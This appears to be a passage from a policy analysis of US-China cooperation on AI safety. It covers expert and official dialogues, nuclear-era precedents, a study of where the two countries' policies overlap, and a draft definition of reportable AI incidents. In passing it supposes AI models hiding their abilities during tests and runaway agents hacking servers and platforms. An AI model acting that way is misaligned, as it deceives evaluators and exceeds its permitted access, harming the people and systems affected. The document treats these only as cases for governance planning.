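Xiao writes that Beijing sees a contradiction in US policy, because Washington says it wants to discuss shared dangers from frontier AI but also treats China's AI development as a strategic threat and keeps adding restrictions. Within a few months, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released Kimi K3, then proposed the incident alerts in September. Chinese officials could see either the proposal or the threat as the real policy and the other as bargaining.

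Chinese officials may also misjudge the relationship between the American government and the AI labs. Asia Society warns that close cooperation between the two strengthens a belief in Beijing that the labs are becoming part of the national-security state. Officials who believe this might mistake Anthropic's arguments about chip controls for government policy. They might also wrongly think CAISI can order a company to fix a dangerous model.

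Warnings from China have few reliable routes to the right Americans. According to Asia Society, US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. If researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory discovered that an American model hid its abilities during tests, they could write to the developer or to CAISI. They could also ask He Lifeng's office to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, but his department might not know what to do with a technical report. American security officials might suspect that the researchers were trying to gain access to the model.

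Even a good contact may not last, because much of the senior leadership in American agencies changes with the administration. The Chinese officials who had met the State Department's envoy in Geneva lost their contact this way.

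## How official and expert talks can inform one another

Expert dialogues can preserve some of what governments lose when officials leave. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began in Trump's first term and continued under Biden with largely the same teams. In April 2024, weeks before the Geneva talks, Brookings saw "considerable opportunity" for official and unofficial dialogues to inform one another. The official channel lapsed after that one round, so the two governments have hardly tried connecting the two kinds of dialogue on AI. American, Soviet and Chinese scientists have tried it on nuclear weapons, and those results are easier to judge.

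### What experts can give officials

In *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, Tsinghua researchers Sun and Liu (2024) suggested that the government talks could start with AI terminology. Experts can prepare by listing the two countries' definitions side by side and marking the terms that caused arguments. Without adopting any of the definitions, an American official would then know, for example, to explain "loss of control" in a sentence before the interpreter starts.

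Experts can also find out whether a subject is safe to raise. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed exercises for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, said at the 2025 Brookings webinar that one of the first scenarios involved nuclear weapons. Schneider had wondered whether the teams were ready for it and found that they were. An official who hears this can raise the same subject with less fear that the other delegation will refuse to discuss it.

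Experts from both countries can draft a measure and put the disputed words in brackets, as diplomats do. Officials can then see what the experts accept and where they disagree, before either government commits to anything.

Drafting also brings out objections early. Suppose an American expert proposes that each government report AI incidents within a day, and a Chinese colleague replies that Beijing would see a report as an admission of guilt. American officials can then add a line saying that reporting an incident is not an admission of guilt. Otherwise they might first hear the objection from He Lifeng, who would probably have no instructions for resolving it.

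### What officials can give experts

Experts can spend years on proposals that governments will not take up. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* describes a poll in which people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and people in unofficial talks on AI safety, rated twelve possible topics for value and feasibility. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but those from the official talks rated only two topics, including nuclear risk, above 50 per cent for feasibility. Experts may still want to work on an unlikely topic, but they should know that they are probably preparing it for a later government.

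Officials can also refer questions they have left open to experts. For example, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI both as covering all military decisions and as covering only major operations. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A rule covering all decisions might forbid that, depending on whether the gun's software counts as AI, while a rule covering only major operations would not. Retired officers and engineers from both countries could list the systems that the two versions would treat differently, and officials could then say which version they meant.

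Advance notice of the agenda would help too. Ryan Hass told Brookings that the delegations went to Geneva with different expectations about the agenda and results, and that they must align them before meeting again. If a Chinese scholar knew that MOST wanted to discuss model evaluation, he or she could tell American colleagues, who could suggest that CAISI send an evaluator.

### Briefings, people and working groups

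Before each expert meeting, officials need to brief their own country's experts on which questions matter and which subjects are closed. Soon afterwards, the experts need to report what the other side said and, separately, their own interpretation of it. The separation is important because "Two participants didn't object to a 24-hour deadline" can become "Beijing accepts a 24-hour deadline" after two retellings.

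The Chinese team has an advantage in continuity. Xiao Qian said at the 2025 webinar that it draws on nearly 30 experts, who meet internally between rounds even though not all of them attend every session. American officials could ask for something similar, so that experts could take up Washington's questions without waiting six months for the next meeting in Munich.

People who move between government and expert talks can shorten the process because they know what each needs, how a memo reaches a minister, and which agency will object to it. Colin Kahl, for example, was the Pentagon's head of policy before he led the American team. But such people can also bring their old department's position into expert talks that are supposed to be free of it.

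For technical questions, the two governments could set up a joint working group that sends narrow questions to experts. David Edelman, the former White House official on the American team, described a related arrangement to Brookings, a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity on which he served for years. Its members tried to anticipate where policy was going and devise common understandings, and governments could then adopt some of the results or none. One such group, with American and Chinese members, agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, but the next group failed to agree on a report in 2017.

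An AI working group would also need people who have dealt with real failures. Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) included Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, and discussed how companies could bring first-hand experience to unofficial talks. An engineer who has traced a runaway agent through server logs, for example, knows which facts a developer can establish in the first hour and which take a week.

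Everyone involved needs to know what they may pass on. Many expert meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not who said it. The rule offers little protection when only one person in the room builds models, because the remark itself may identify the speaker. Hosts could instead let speakers specify whether a remark is free to report, may be shared only with governments and without names, or may not be repeated. Officials who give experts a question should also say whether the experts may reveal its source.

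### How the exchange can go wrong

Foreign hosts may mistake an expert for an envoy. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites Henry Kissinger's 2023 discussions with Xi about AI risks as an example of unofficial diplomacy. On a trip to Beijing that July, Kissinger, who had long been out of office, also met China's defence minister, who had refused to meet the US defence secretary a month earlier. The White House called it unfortunate that a private citizen could have a conversation that the government could not. Former officials are useful in these talks because Chinese leaders listen to them, but that same access can lead their hosts to think they speak for the government.

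Governments and experts can also contradict each other. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted a binding compact on dangerous AI capabilities, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejects global governance. A Chinese official who receives both messages might treat the scientists' text as a hint of future US policy. American officials can prevent this without silencing the scientists by telling their Chinese counterparts which expert proposals the administration is considering and which it is not.

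When experts work closely with officials, the officials find it harder to disown what the experts say. If an American expert circulates a phrase and Treasury Secretary Bessent uses it a month later, Chinese participants will probably read the expert's next draft as an offer from the Treasury. The American experts would then become cautious, and participants would lose the freedom to try out bad ideas. Holding some meetings without any official briefing could limit the damage.

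Officials can also take over the agenda of expert talks, often with the experts' consent. Officials need results for the next summit and prefer subjects on which agreement is close. Before the first AI talks, Joe Wang, a former State Department and NSC official, said that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). If experts worked only on such subjects, they would have little time for the harder question of what both governments should do if AI systems begin to do most AI research. The hosts should therefore choose part of each agenda without consulting either government.

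### Did the experts bring about the Lima statement?

The dates don't support Andrew Forrest's claim that the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary led to the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The teams published the glossary in August 2024, four months after Brookings announced the two teams' shared understanding on the subject. The first six terms they compared dealt with weapons, autonomy and lethality, and none was specifically about nuclear command.

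The exercises are a more plausible source of the principle. Lu Chuanying, who took part on the Chinese side, said that players did not want events to get out of hand and did not know how the AI would behave. Almost all of them repeatedly stressed that a human should stay in the loop. But this shows only how the experts may have reached the principle, and American officials had reached it in a different way.

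The Pentagon had already made the commitment in its 2022 nuclear review. Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy at the time, so the principle may have come into the expert talks from the US government.

By late 2023, the idea of a US-China agreement on AI in nuclear command was widely discussed. Before the November summit, specialists told Breaking Defense that the issue could become a key point of agreement, and the outlet reported signs that the Chinese were receptive. In early 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended such an agreement to both governments as a "tangible early win". In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitments that the United States, Britain and France had made. In October, a Biden administration memorandum barred using AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to *China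 says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024).

Beijing's decision to agree when it did still needs explaining. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before, and Nover describes months of Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks of any kind. Beijing may have objected to the talks more than to the principle, and a single sentence let it endorse the principle without resuming them. The sentence also committed Beijing to little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it did not amount to a formal agreement.

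By April 2024 the two teams had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, but the presidents included neither point in the Lima sentence. If agreement among experts had been the main reason for that sentence, it would be odd for only one of their points to appear in it. A simpler explanation is that American officials were pressing Beijing on the point that did appear.

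Researchers would need stronger evidence than the experts' own recollections to show that the experts caused the change. A memo from a Chinese participant to the foreign ministry or the military, dated before Beijing changed its position, would be strong evidence. So would a draft of the Lima text containing a phrase that the experts had used and American officials had not. A Chinese negotiator might also explain which objection the experts' work had removed. No such evidence is public. The expert talks probably made agreement somewhat easier by showing American officials that Chinese specialists accepted the principle, but official pressure seems to have mattered more.

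Leaders can also influence experts. In May 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed extending the Lima understanding to other nuclear powers, including Britain, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*.

### Missile defences, earthquakes and a dictionary

The Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957, provide a stronger case. At a meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Soviet scientists were unconvinced, since defending one's own people seemed obviously good to them. Premier Alexei Kosygin still took that view when he met President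 Lyndon Johnson in June 1967.

The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty organised a smaller group of American and Soviet scientists that continued the argument. Henry Kissinger took part in these discussions before he became national security adviser in 1969. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to missile defences at two sites.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that these contacts helped change Soviet thinking. The evidence is stronger than for Lima because Soviet officials began with the opposite view, and historians have questioned participants and used Soviet records. But Moscow had other reasons to sign the treaty. Its defences were expensive and ineffective, and in 1969 the US Senate had narrowly allowed an American system to go ahead. The experts' argument also took eight years to become a treaty, and a forecast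 about next year's AI would be long out of date by then.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet site. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests and argued that nobody could reliably detect small underground explosions. But the recordings showed that seismic waves travelled unusually well through the region's rock, which made small explosions easier to detect.

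The project also showed that Moscow would admit foreign scientists and their instruments to an area it had kept closed. But when the Soviet military resumed testing in 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their equipment during the explosions. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions together at both countries' test sites, and in 1990 they agreed on verification rules that brought two treaties from the 1970s into force.

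The scientists could not have done this without political support. Evgeny Velikhov, who arranged the project for the Academy, advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and Gorbachev already wanted a test ban. The scientists contributed measurements that officials in both countries could check. AI researchers could similarly run the same tests on a Chinese open model in both countries and publish the results together. That would give MOST and CAISI shared facts without requiring either to trust the other's unpublished data.

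US and Chinese scientists set their own precedent in 2008, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and a Chinese scientists' group on arms control published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The two groups had been meeting for about 20 years. Some ordinary translations had been misleading. *Weishe*, the usual Chinese translation of "deterrence", can also cover forcing an opponent to do something. An American could therefore miss a threat when a Chinese officer endorsed *weishe*, and a Chinese officer could mistake an American speech about deterrence for a threat.

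China later led the five recognised nuclear powers in compiling an official glossary, first published in 2015. It is unclear how much the scientists influenced it. Xiao told the Brookings webinar that the 2022 version, which followed ten years of difficult discussions, had encouraged the AI teams to try a glossary of their own. Beijing is evidently willing to lead official work on terminology, but an AI glossary that took ten years would describe systems no longer in use.

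### Where the two countries' documents overlap

Experts also have to choose what to work on. To help with this, Siddiqui and colleagues compared what the two countries' governments and companies had written for audiences at home. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Twenty came from state executive bodies, 16 from companies and three from the Chinese Communist Party, and the rest included two draft AI laws by Chinese scholars. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports because they wanted to see each country's domestic priorities.

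Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages. They labelled each passage with the risk or policy it discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them then independently judged how much the countries agreed on each subject and settled their own disagreements by discussion. They rated agreement "strong" if most or all of the material showed it, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

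| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluation; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

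Many of the "moderate" ratings reflect differences in the details. Both countries wanted developers to test models, but Washington worried about models helping with weapons and cyberattacks, while Chinese testing focused more on political content. CAICT, the testing institute under MIIT, did test for content about hazardous chemicals, but it classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

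Siddiqui and colleagues sorted their recommendations by who should hold the talks. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Standards bodies would discuss the safety of commercial products, and companies would work on labelling AI-generated content. Unofficial dialogues would explore newer ideas, such as registering models and using AI to make other AI systems safer. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises one of the unofficial dialogues the paper recommends for discussing these ideas.

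The results are dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, especially Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The Chinese documents predate TC260's Framework 2.0, which discusses loss of control and weapons knowledge at length, so the overlap on dangerous capabilities may now be larger. The researchers did not calculate how often their independent judgements matched. They also caution that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. For example, two governments could agree about user transparency and gain little from a meeting on it.

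The most relevant result for the AI incident channel is that in 2024 the two countries' documents had little in common on who should disclose what. The channel will be of little use unless the countries share information about failures.

### Defining a reportable AI incident

Defining a reportable incident would be a good first test of the exchange, because the two governments have agreed to build a channel but have not publicly said what it should be used to report. On 3 October, a week after the leaders' announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington would propose. Bessent later said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models, EconoTimes reported. "Should be able to" permits an alert but does not require one, and "serious" has no agreed meaning.

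At the Brookings event on 6 October, Kyle Chan had proposed that the governments start with "selective sharing", China Daily reported. They would first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure requirements for later. Matt Sheehan wanted a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders or might, and hoped the talks would become a structured, continuing dialogue. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported similar interest among experts in designated protocols for communication.

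Experts could turn these ideas into a first draft, such as this one:

*An incident is reportable when an AI system developed or operated in one country has entered a computer system without permission, or disrupted an essential service, and the other country is affected or soon may be.*

The draft deliberately leaves out intent. Lu told the webinar that governments had long worked on norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but could not verify compliance and ended up accusing each other. Engineers can often tell within hours that an agent has entered a server, but governments may argue for years about who intended it to. AI Safety in China reports that a scholar at Tsinghua's security centre has also warned that one country could misread a malfunction as a deliberate attack. A notice that waited for proof of intent would come too late to prevent such a mistake.

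The experts would also have to define "AI system" by what the software does, for example as "software that chooses and carries out actions with little human direction". Washington could then keep "SI incidents" in the title while Beijing keeps "AI incidents".

Existing rules can supply other parts, though they differ widely. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators four hours. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report in most cases. Its clause on loss of control applied only if someone died or was injured, which would exclude most hacking by runaway agents. If the two governments want alerts within a day, they cannot rely on a domestic rule that gives developers 15 days to report.

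The experts would then try the draft on real and invented cases. This would show officials the decisions that only they can make.

| Case | Result under the draft | What officials must decide |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health data portal | Not reportable unless it could also reach China | Whether incidents in third countries count |
| Runaway OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, where Chinese developers publish models | Reportable if Chinese accounts or files are at risk | Whether risk to a shared platform is enough |
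| Criminals abroad use a modified Chinese open model to attack a US hospital | Reportable by China, which may know nothing about it | Who gives warning about a model that anyone can download |
| A laboratory finds that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen | Not reportable | Whether dangerous test results belong in the channel |
| A military AI system wrongly identifies a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material | Not reportable | Whether to cover military systems or leave them to military hotlines |

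Officials would also have to decide who may send an alert, whether companies must report to their own governments first, and whether an alert implies legal responsibility. Experts can explain the consequences of each choice, but they cannot decide for the CAC whether a Chinese developer must disclose an embarrassing failure, or for Washington whether an American company must let the Treasury tell Beijing about one.

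The officials might decide to include third countries when the same agent could spread further, exclude laboratory tests, and leave military systems to the defence ministries. The experts would then rewrite the text to reflect these decisions and test whether people in the two countries would apply it in the same way. An American and a Chinese team could each classify the same 20 cases independently. If each team marked ten as reportable, they would agree on about ten of the 20 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the teams achieve. Agreement on 14 cases would be four better than chance, out of a possible ten, for a score of 0.4. Agreement on 18 would score 0.8.

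The cases on which the teams still disagreed would be the most useful part of their report. If both teams understood the facts but disagreed about open models, officials would have to settle the matter, but if the teams had read "essential service" differently, the experts could fix the wording themselves. They could finish a round in a few weeks by video, using public accounts of past incidents, as Chan suggested.

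The definition would need revision once the channel was in use. Officials could give the experts a record of each alert, how long it took to arrive, and whether the recipient could act on it. They would first remove names and network addresses. If most alerts were trivial, the experts could propose a higher threshold. If one government learned of a serious incident from the press, the experts could identify the wording that had allowed the other government not to report it.
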